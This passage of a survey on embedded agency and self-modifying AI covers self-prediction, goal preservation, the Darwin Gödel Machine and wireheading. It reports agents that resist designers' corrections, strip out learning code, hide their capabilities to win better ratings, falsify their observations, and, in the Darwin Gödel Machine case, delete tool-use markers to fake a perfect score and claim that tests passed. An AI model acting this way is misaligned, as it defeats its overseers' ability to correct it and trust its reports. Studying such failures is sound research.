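Joint beliefs allow the agent to learn about others from itself. Suppose there are two kinds of player, cautious and bold, and the agent is equally likely to be either. If it thinks that the other player is always of the same kind, discovering that it is cautious tells it what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues measure this link as

similarity = log₂ [ w(policy, environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment)) ]

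where w is the agent's initial probability. Here the pair "I am cautious and so is the other player" has probability 1/2, and each half of it also has probability 1/2, so the similarity is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. If the two players' kinds were independent, it would be 0. An embedded agent whose beliefs contain no such links behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that keeps itself and its environment apart.

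Similarity lowers the limit on total prediction error, in the example from 2 bits with separate beliefs to 1 bit with linked ones. These are only upper limits, so linked beliefs may not predict better in practice, and they can do worse if the players are less alike than the agent assumed. Meulemans and colleagues argue that some linking is still right, because different AI systems may come from the same base model, and agents that face similar problems may develop similar solutions. They also prove that a simplicity-weighted prior always links the beliefs, because a universe with two identical agents needs only one agent's program in its description, and so has a shorter description than a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

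The agent's beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, which now means that its list of hypotheses includes the actual universe, with the agent in it. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that use the oracle, can provide this. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use its own predictions. An agent can therefore use the inductor to predict others who use it to predict the agent. The class of policies the inductor allows contains agents that approximate the best embedded policy as closely as one likes.

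### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the copy does, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1.

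Meulemans and colleagues analyze two identical agents that play a game repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player. If the agent believes with probability p that the other is a copy, its expected gain from cooperating is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it cooperates once p exceeds one half.

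Suppose p starts at 0.2, so both agents begin by defecting. Let m be the probability that a random policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. The history has probability m if the agents are copies, because one policy produces both sets of moves, and m² if they are independent. The odds that they are copies are therefore (0.2 × m)/(0.8 × m²), or 0.25/m, which rise as m falls. The values of m below are illustrative.

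| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.53 | +0.06 |

After three rounds of defection, both agents switch to cooperation and cooperate forever after. If m never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever, so the outcome depends on the initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues think that a preference for simple universes justifies a high initial probability of a copy.

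A Nash equilibrium can't explain this cooperation, because it assumes that the other player's policy would stay the same if one player deviated. Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium*, which replaces that assumption with an agreed rule for how the other policies would differ. If the rule is that copies always act alike, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But someone has to supply the rule, and a causal decision theorist would reject this one. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing evidentially: it opens new routes to cooperation, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Neither reason shows that it is the right way to choose, and evidential reasoning also leaves the fair's organiser without a tent.

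An agent with separate beliefs can also cooperate if it thinks its move causes the other player to copy it. Its behaviour would be the same, but that belief would be false.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

The five-and-ten problem also arises for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, if an agent is certain that it won't take the ten dollars, the probability of any result given that it does is 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability. The agent can meet this requirement by including among its hypotheses just one universe in which everything happens at random.

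The division then has an answer, but it may be wrong. Suppose an agent believes that taking the ten would bring disaster. It takes the five every time, its predictions all come true, and it never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, *any* set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium in the weaker sense that each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and nothing it experiences contradicts them. A grain of truth therefore makes the agent's predictions accurate for what it actually experiences, but does not ensure that it acts well. The agent has to explore to correct such beliefs, and the value that Bayesian planning places on new information is often too small to outweigh the expected disaster.

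In the universes of Meulemans and colleagues, actions and percepts still alternate, so the agent knows from the start which events are its own actions. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) is a more radical alternative, which Wyeth and Hutter place outside the AIXI framework. It is a theory of *naturalised induction*, the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. Demski and Garrabrant describe one approach to this problem, which gives the agent a hypothesis about the universe and a separate "bridging hypothesis" that connects the universe to what the agent knows by introspection. Kosoy's agent instead has beliefs about the physical universe and about which computations take place in it, and its own program is one of those computations. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent represents its beliefs as sets of probability distributions and prepares for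 the worst one in the set.

Predicting oneself is also easier if one's policy stays fixed. Meulemans and colleagues list the properties that a theory of embedded universal intelligence should have, and prove that theirs has them. They say that the list leaves out the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. Their agent can be uncertain about which policy it follows and can learn more about it from every action, but none of its actions can replace that policy. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedding allows such replacements, but has no comparable account of how the agent learns.

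## When will an agent rewrite its own policy or goal?

A program that can edit its own files can replace its policy, unlike the agents of Meulemans and colleagues. Whether it has reason to do so depends on how it calculates the value of the result. One way of calculating that value provably preserves the agent's original goal if the agent never chooses badly, but even small errors of choice can undo this guarantee.

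### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he calls drives, unless designers explicitly counteract them. One drive is to preserve the current goal. Suppose a program whose only goal is to win chess games could turn itself into one that only writes poems. The chess program has reason to refuse the change because it would win fewer games, which is bad by its current goal, however highly the poetry program would score its own work.

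The argument applies only to changes of goal. The same program has reason to install a better search routine, because that would help it win more games. Omohundro adds in the later *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a system needs a precise model of its own design, and especially of its utility function, before it can redesign itself to serve that function. He therefore expects such systems to write their goals down explicitly.

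The conclusion assumes that the agent predicts how it will behave after the change and judges that behaviour by its old goal. Everitt and colleagues show that the conclusion can fail if either assumption is false.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that meets both premises by design. Its initial software has a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the utility function, which takes the cost of computing time into account. It generates possible replacement programs and looks for a proof that

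utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of leaving the software as it is

Once it finds such a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Under this rule, "leaving the software as it is" includes continuing the search and adopting any better replacement it would find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that waiting for a larger improvement is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided its axioms are consistent. The optimum is relative to the proof searcher and axioms the machine started with.

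The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than the installation takes. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It has no general reason to stay intelligent. If repeating one action forever as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

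Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites even with unlimited computing power. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because humans cannot do much about such rewrites either. His answer is weaker in practice than in mathematics, since an engineer can try out a change without proving that it will help.

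The search is also slow. It tries programs that write proofs, and a program's share of the running time halves with each extra bit of length. A program 50 bits long gets about one part in 10¹⁵, so the search can take about 10¹⁵ times as long as that program would need alone. In theory this factor is only a constant, because it does not grow with the difficulty of the task.

### Actions that also choose the next policy

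Everitt and colleagues replace the proof searcher with a simpler device. They split each action in the standard model into two parts. One part affects the world, as before, and the other selects the policy that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that always selects its current policy never changes. In a second version, the agent selects its next utility function instead, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that function.

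The second version is hardly more restrictive than the first, because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. An agent that can choose its utility function can therefore give itself any behaviour.

The agent selects policies by name, for instance as the text of a program, and some policies must lack names. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do after each possible history, and histories include the names of policies chosen earlier, so there are always more policies than names.

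Accidents count as modifications too. A robot that patches its own code changes its future policy, and so does a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. As in the standard model, ordinary learning doesn't count. This model exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any step, so that a guarantee for this agent also covers agents with fewer options.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

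In the standard model, the value of an action is the utility of the next history plus the discounted value of everything after it. This formula becomes ambiguous when actions can change the agent's utility function or policy. The agent could evaluate the future with its current utility function, u, or with the new one, u′. It could also assume that it will keep following its current policy, π, or that it will follow the new one, π′.

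Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. With invented payoffs, let the discount factor γ be 0.9. Honest play earns 0.6 a step, and play after the change earns 0.1, because the changed agent has no reason to play well. The agent can make one more good move in the same step as the change.

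| Agent | Value of an action | Rewrite utility to 1 | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(hae) + γV(hae, π)] | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | E[u(hae) + γV(hae, π)] | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | E[u(hae) + γV(hae, π′)] | 1.5 | 6 |

Here V is the value of what follows if the agent next uses the policy in brackets. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two keep using u. Honest play has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 for all three.

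The *hedonistic* agent scores every step after the rewrite at 1, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No step can score more than 1, so no other policy can beat this total. This argument is the whole proof of the first theorem, which says that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that is 1 everywhere. The theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how the rewrite will change its play, because every way of playing then scores 1. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and to stop anyone from changing the function back. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and Everitt and colleagues don't work out when each outcome would occur.

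The *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal, but assumes that its present policy will continue whatever it installs. It expects 0.6 a step either way. By the second theorem, changing only the modification part of an action never changes the action's value to such an agent, because its beliefs and utility function don't depend on modifications and it predicts its later behaviour from the old policy. Some optimal ignorant agents never modify themselves, while others wreck their own code without expecting any loss. Agents modelled as separate from their environment are typically ignorant in this sense. Q-learning made the same error with the whisky in Miles's grid.

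The *realistic* agent expects 0.6 from the last good move and 0.1 a step from then on:

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5

The realistic agent therefore does not change its utility function. If the other two agents changed theirs, they would also get 1.5 as measured by the original utility function. They differ from the realistic agent only because they do not count the loss.

The third theorem is that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later installs also takes optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. To see why, suppose the agent installed a policy that would do worse than the initial one after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so this would lower its expected utility. It could have avoided this loss by keeping the initial policy and taking the same action in the world, with the same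 expected percepts. Installing the worse policy was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the initial policy is optimal. So the new policy must act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each later policy.

The agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, as long as its choices remain equally good. The new policy may also contain bad instructions for situations that the agent's own actions prevent. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, but this is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

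Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic value function is the expected original utility, correctly calculated. The theorem also shows that this goal survives any number of rewrites without a separate penalty for modification. Designers would find it hard to write a penalty that allowed useful changes and forbade all others.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

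The proof requires that the agent's utility function and beliefs do not depend on its modifications. The simpleton's gambit violates this because its reward depends on the agent's code. The agent must also know what each modification will do, so the theorem does not cover a robot that cuts a cable without knowing that the cable powers its own computer. Everitt and colleagues name the assumption that the agent knows these effects as the next one to relax. They also leave out changes that somebody else makes to the agent.

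Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem protects only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. The realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function with a constant, but it may alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The realistic agent also protects a mistaken goal. Suppose the designers notice that their reward function encourages the agent to drag out games it has already won, and they write a corrected one. If play under the corrected function would earn 0.1 a step by the old one, then, as before, accepting the correction is worth 1.5 and refusing it is worth 6. The agent therefore has reason to refuse the correction and to stop the designers from installing it themselves. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it does not resist such corrections, and some have designed agents that accept changes to their reward function.

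An agent may also remove mechanisms it needs for learning. If designers teach an agent its goals by updating its utility function as evidence arrives, a realistic agent has reason to modify itself to stop these updates. It would have no such reason if a single fixed utility function already specified how the evidence should affect its scores. Designers may also make an agent take random actions so that it can discover errors in its beliefs. Random actions usually lower expected utility according to those beliefs, so the agent may remove the code that produces them.

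### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents do not always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the realistic agent and introduce four kinds of imperfection:

- *Imperfect optimisation*: the agent's choice may be worth up to ε less than the best one.
- *Inaccurate utility*: the agent's score for a history may differ from the correct score by up to ε.
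- *Inaccurate beliefs*: the probability it gives to any event at the next step may be wrong by up to ε.
- *Wrong discounting*: the agent gives too little weight to the future.

They ask how much expected future utility the agent can lose, measured from step t onwards. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, where the most an agent could possibly lose is 10, their formulas give these upper limits:

| Imperfection | Upper limit on the loss | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
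|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but no more than 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The harm from self-modification can grow exponentially only if the agent optimises imperfectly. For example, a successor might behave perfectly for 66 steps and then earn nothing. Seen from the first step, discounting shrinks that later loss to at most 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or 0.0096, so an agent that can misjudge its options by 0.01 may install the successor. From step 67, the agent loses everything it could still have earned. An agent that couldn't modify itself would choose afresh at step 67 and again come within 0.01 of the best result.

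A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong knowledge does not drift like this, because it rejects every successor that looks worse by its own beliefs and utility function. Its original error therefore never grows.

A constant loss can still be large, for example when an agent discounts future utility too heavily. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose either full utility for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and full utility forever after. The agent values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct discount factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. An agent that couldn't modify itself would make the same mistake.

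These limits describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues prove that some agents come close to them, but not that a typical agent would choose such a successor. Like Everitt and colleagues, they also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and they include no mechanism for correcting the agent. Someone who really values the future with a discount factor of 0.9 loses at most 0.01 through imperfect optimisation. The danger arises when designers care about the distant future and use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.99, the limit would take more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

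It might help if the agent knew about its own errors and therefore avoided modifying itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, but note that the agent's reasoning about its errors would also contain errors. Their result also makes the realistic agent's resistance to correction more worrying, because designers would need to correct an agent whose behaviour gets worse with each rewrite.

### Why proof is not enough to trust a successor

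An agent might try to avoid such mistakes by demanding a proof, as the Gödel machine does, but this runs into the *Löbian obstacle* when the successor also relies on proofs.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and may open a gate only after proving from its axioms that this is safe. It considers installing a faster version of itself with the same axioms and the same rule. To approve the new version, it has to prove that every gate the new version opens will be safe to open. It can easily prove that the new version opens a gate only if the axioms prove it safe. But it also has to prove that if the axioms prove that opening the gate is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the five-and-ten problem, the program can prove this only for gates it can already prove safe to open. It would have to work through the new version's decisions in advance, which would defeat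 the purpose of installing a faster version.

Adding an axiom helps only for a while. If the program also assumes that its original axioms never prove anything false, it can approve a version that uses only the original axioms. But that version lacks the extra assumption, so it cannot approve another version like itself. With this approach, each generation has to use weaker axioms than the one before.

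Schmidhuber says that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. Because of the obstacle, such proofs will probably be hard to find when the later rewrites depend on proofs not yet seen. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove. Fallenstein and Soares's proof-based agent has the same difficulty. People trust their own future reasoning without such a proof, and the self-editing systems that researchers have built don't use proofs either.

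### Coding agents that edit themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that gives programming tasks to a language model and lets it run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. At each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

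Miles's copying agent kept only modifications that raised its reward, but the Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps poor performers because they may lead to better agents later. The best agent in the main run had two ancestors that scored below their parents, and a rule that required an improvement every time would have rejected both.

The main run lasted 80 iterations and took about two weeks. It used SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects. Zhang and colleagues did a second run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages.

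| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The two Polyglot results show why the highest score in a search needs a separate check. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, but the best agent did noticeably worse on the full set, probably in part because the search had selected it for its results on the 50 tasks in the smaller set. But much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had not been used to select it. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent.

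The useful edits were ordinary engineering improvements. The agent learned to replace a piece of text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the first agent make all the edits, progress soon levelled off. A version without an archive also did worse, because one bad edit made all later ones harder.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that this kind of editing doesn't extend what the system can compute in principle. It treats the agent's code and the archive as internal state, and the language model and test results as outside resources. A fixed program with access to the same resources could simulate the whole process. Self-editing can still make the system perform much better in limited time.

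### Successors and their scores

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by the researchers turns test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The original design assumed that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code, which holds for programming but would not hold for writing poetry. The new system improved about as much as the old one on the Polyglot coding benchmark, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance, and these changes to its editing procedure also helped when the researchers moved it to grading mathematics. The language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version of the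 agent to modify next stayed fixed. The researchers say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other successors change how the search proceeds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by the performance of all its descendants instead of by its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but in practice the system can only estimate it. Most self-edits respond to a single failure on a single task, so the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also bases edits on one agent's attempts at several tasks, or on a comparison of two agents' attempts at the same task. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes in the same line of work, edits its own tools while working on a problem.

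The reported scores have risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Self-Improving Coding Agent rose from 17 to 53 per cent on part of SWE-bench, and that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent on a 60-task subset. In 2026, Liu and colleagues reached 78.3 per cent on a 60-task subset and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. These systems used different language models and different sets of tasks, so the scores don't show which method of self-editing works best.

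### An agent that disabled a check

Zhang and colleagues report one case in which the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated its own test. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call, with invented results, instead of using the tool. It once reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues set the system to work on this fault for 150 iterations, with a maximum score of 2. The agent's code recorded markers whenever it really used a tool, and the check counted any markers in the model's own text as a sign of an imitated tool call.

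One agent reached 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had learned to detect invented tool calls and had tried ways of handling them, such as deleting them from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two edits, without solving the problem. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to detect. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a structured format, so the edit doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. A search that rewards high scores can favour such an edit whatever the reason for it.

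The agent left the scoring function unchanged and altered only the record that the function read. This is input tampering, which Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover. The agent cheated even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from it, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. So hiding a check helps but is not enough. AIDE², another self-editing system, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

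Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems a part that they cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This conflicts with the aim of making everything editable. *Hyperagents* says that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change its own evaluation too. As the chess example shows, the result would then depend on whether the old or the new evaluation was used to judge the change. A new evaluation that gave every agent full marks would always be kept if it was used to judge itself, as happens with the hedonistic agent. Under the old evaluation, it would be kept only if it did well by the original standard.

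## Why would an agent falsify its own observations?

The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its markers got a perfect score because the checker scored a record instead of the work. Whether an agent benefits from falsifying a record depends on which part of the loop its goal refers to. Putting a lamp next to the sensor helps a heating agent whose goal is for the sensor to read 20 degrees, but not one whose goal is for the room to be at 20 degrees.

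### Four places to put a goal

In the four-map model, a utility function can score environment states, observations, internal states or actions. The heating agent could have any of these four kinds of utility function.

| The goal scores | The heating agent wants | Tampering that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| environment states | the room to be at 20 degrees | none, if the goal ignores the sensor |
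| observations | the sensor to read 20 | warming the sensor with a lamp |
| internal states | its stored value to be 20 | the lamp, or overwriting the stored value |
| actions | to send a certain signal to the heater | none, because it can simply send the signal |

An agent with a goal over its internal states can cheat by changing its memory directly or by changing the observations that feed it. An agent with a goal over observations usually has no reason to alter its memory. Neither agent is making a mistake, since the lamp fully satisfies the goal over observations. Goals can also be mixed. Someone who wants everybody to be happy but refuses to lie has a goal over both the state of the world and her own actions.

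All these goals are *consequential*, because they score the results of the agent's actions. A *structural* goal scores one of the four maps instead. Suppose an agent wants a human overseer's approval. With a consequential goal, it looks for the action that will win the most approval, which might be to persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves a high score. With a structural goal, it looks for the decide map that the overseer would rate most highly. A rule for openly manipulating the overseer would get a low rating, so this agent has less reason to manipulate. But it might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

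Structural goals also have problems. Rating a decision rule requires knowing which inputs it will face, and those inputs depend partly on the rule. For example, people ask easier questions of a system that seems less capable, so a question-answering agent could improve its rating by hiding what it can do. The distinction between structural goals and goals about the environment also depends on the boundary between agent and environment. If an agent came to regard itself as the whole universe, a goal about its own decisions would turn into a goal about environment states.

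It is also hard to tell from behaviour which kind of goal an agent has. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. She may care about the real world, or she may care only about her observations and intensely dislike the sight of herself entering the machine. Both explanations fit her behaviour, though the first is simpler. An agent that doesn't yet know it can fool its sensors behaves the same way with either goal. Designers therefore can't choose the kind of goal just by rewarding good behaviour. If they reward an agent for actions that people approve of, they equally reward it for creating situations in which people approve of its actions.

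### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied what agents do when they can rewrite their own percepts. Their *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent. With each action, the agent also submits a program d, and the box applies it to whatever the world sends:

what the agent observes = d(what the world sends)

At first, the program leaves the agent's observations unchanged. The environment has no access to the program, so it cannot penalize the agent for using it. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box to deceive themselves. They present their answers as arguments, not full proofs.

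A *reward-seeking* agent can program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least p, because it brings 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Acting honestly is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since the agent might get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

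p > 1/(2 − r)

or sooner. If honest work earns 0.6 per step, the threshold is about 0.71, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure of the box as it needs to be. They add that building the agent as a Gödel machine would not stop it from using the box. The box really does raise the reward that such a machine would be trying to maximise.

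A *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. This utility halves with every step the agent takes. If the agent needs 10 steps to reach the goal but only 3 to fake the right observations, faking has the higher expected utility whenever its probability of working, p, exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1 per cent.

A *prediction-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complex world, it has to make many errors before it predicts well, but it makes fewer errors learning that the world contains a delusion box than learning everything else. Once the agent has learned about the box, it can program the box to produce a sequence of observations that it can predict perfectly, and ignore the rest of the world.

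The *knowledge-seeking* agent prefers improbable observations because they rule out more of its hypotheses. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it has programmed itself, so it has reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that plans with correct knowledge of its environment, and they conclude only that it will not use the box consistently.

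Of the first three agents, only the reward-seeker can deceive itself and still receive accurate information about everything else, because it needs to falsify only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they lose accurate information about the environment. This matters if the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. A goal-seeking agent may then try to make itself safe before it uses the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because it needs information to survive but new information leads to prediction errors.

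Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers this agent's goal too specialised. Designers usually want an agent to do something for them, such as heat a room, and an agent that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to do it. Hibbard sees the delusion box as a formal version of *wireheading*, which here means that an agent falsifies its own observations. The word comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

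### Fake pictures on the camera

The delusion box gives an agent complete control over its percepts. Everitt and colleagues model a more general case, in which an action changes how the sensor works. Their influence diagram includes a node θ for the relation between the state and the observation:

observation = O(state; θ)

In the heating example, θ would be the sensor's offset. As with the lamp, a path leads from the action through θ and the observation to the reward, so changing θ may be an instrumental goal. *Input tampering* means changing this relation beyond the range the designers intended. Designers expect a robot to change what its camera shows when it turns its head, so that is not input tampering.

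The relation between observations and the world has to concern the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. If a robot holds a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera, the camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the whole state of the world is unchanged. But the image no longer shows where the real diamonds are. An agent can also earn undeserved reward without changing how its observations relate to the features that matter. If the designers gave too high a score to some state, the agent can go to that state. Everitt and colleagues count this as exploiting a badly specified reward, not as tampering.

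In one example of input tampering, an agent can push rocks and diamonds around a grid. It is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area, but it sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. Its reward is the number of diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. One square in the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and another adds a fake rock. These pictures move with the agent, and they all come off if it tries to add a fifth picture. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

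The pictures also block the agent's own view. In the diagram, a second path runs from the observation through the agent's next action to later rewards, so the agent has some reason to keep its observations informative. If a separate camera supplied the reward, this reason would no longer discourage the agent from tampering with that camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function use different observations, so a separate reward sensor is an improvement only if the agent cannot reach it.

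### Rewards over the whole history

A reward based only on the latest view is the same for a diamond and a picture of one, but a reward based on the agent's history can differ, because the history includes the visits to the special square. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function over histories that avoids input tampering. This function rewards the agent only as long as its actions match that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves to the right and then stops.

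This solves the problem in theory, but as Everitt and colleagues point out, anyone who could write such a reward function could write the policy instead and would not need a learning agent. A useful reward function has to detect when the task is done and leave the agent to find a good way of doing it. That becomes difficult if the agent can influence what the observations mean. The assumption that a suitable policy exists is also not trivial, since in an unknown or random environment one exists only if the observations contain some information about the task.

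### Rewards over beliefs

Hibbard proposes computing utility in two steps instead. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, then scores the state of that model rather than the observations. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and from this he concludes that they are reasonably happy. A film fills his senses with false events, but he knows it is a film, so his picture of the real world stays the same.

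The model has to take account of the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the heating agent puts a lamp next to its sensor and then reads 20 degrees. If its model includes the effect of the lamp, the agent believes that the room is still cold, and its utility stays low. In general, the utility of a history h is an average over what may really have happened:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

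Here q is the agent's model, z is a possible sequence of hidden states in that model, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of that sequence given the history.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives small examples of agents that could falsify their observations but do not. In one, a hidden switch takes a random position every four steps and holds it in between. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each step on which it correctly predicted the switch's position. It normally sees the switch, but it can also set its own view to anything. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it falsifies its view, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it does not falsify its view. In another example, the agent has to match a variable that it never sees directly, and Hibbard proves that it will not falsify the observations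 from which it infers that variable.

These examples favour his conclusion because the agents' actions don't affect the environment and their only task is to guess correctly, so accurate information is all they need. A heating agent, by contrast, needs accurate readings only as far as they help it heat the room. Hibbard also relies on the environment being partly random. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned a correct model would gain nothing from further observation, so this kind of utility function would no longer give it a reason to observe. He answers that the real universe is random, and acknowledges that he offers examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

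The designer also has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing it in terms of descriptions that the agent later matches to parts of the model. For example, a designer might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", along with details that identify John Smith. If nothing in the learned model fits the description, the agent fails or has to keep searching. With this approach, errors in the model become errors in the goal, although Hibbard points out that a bad model is dangerous anyway, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself.

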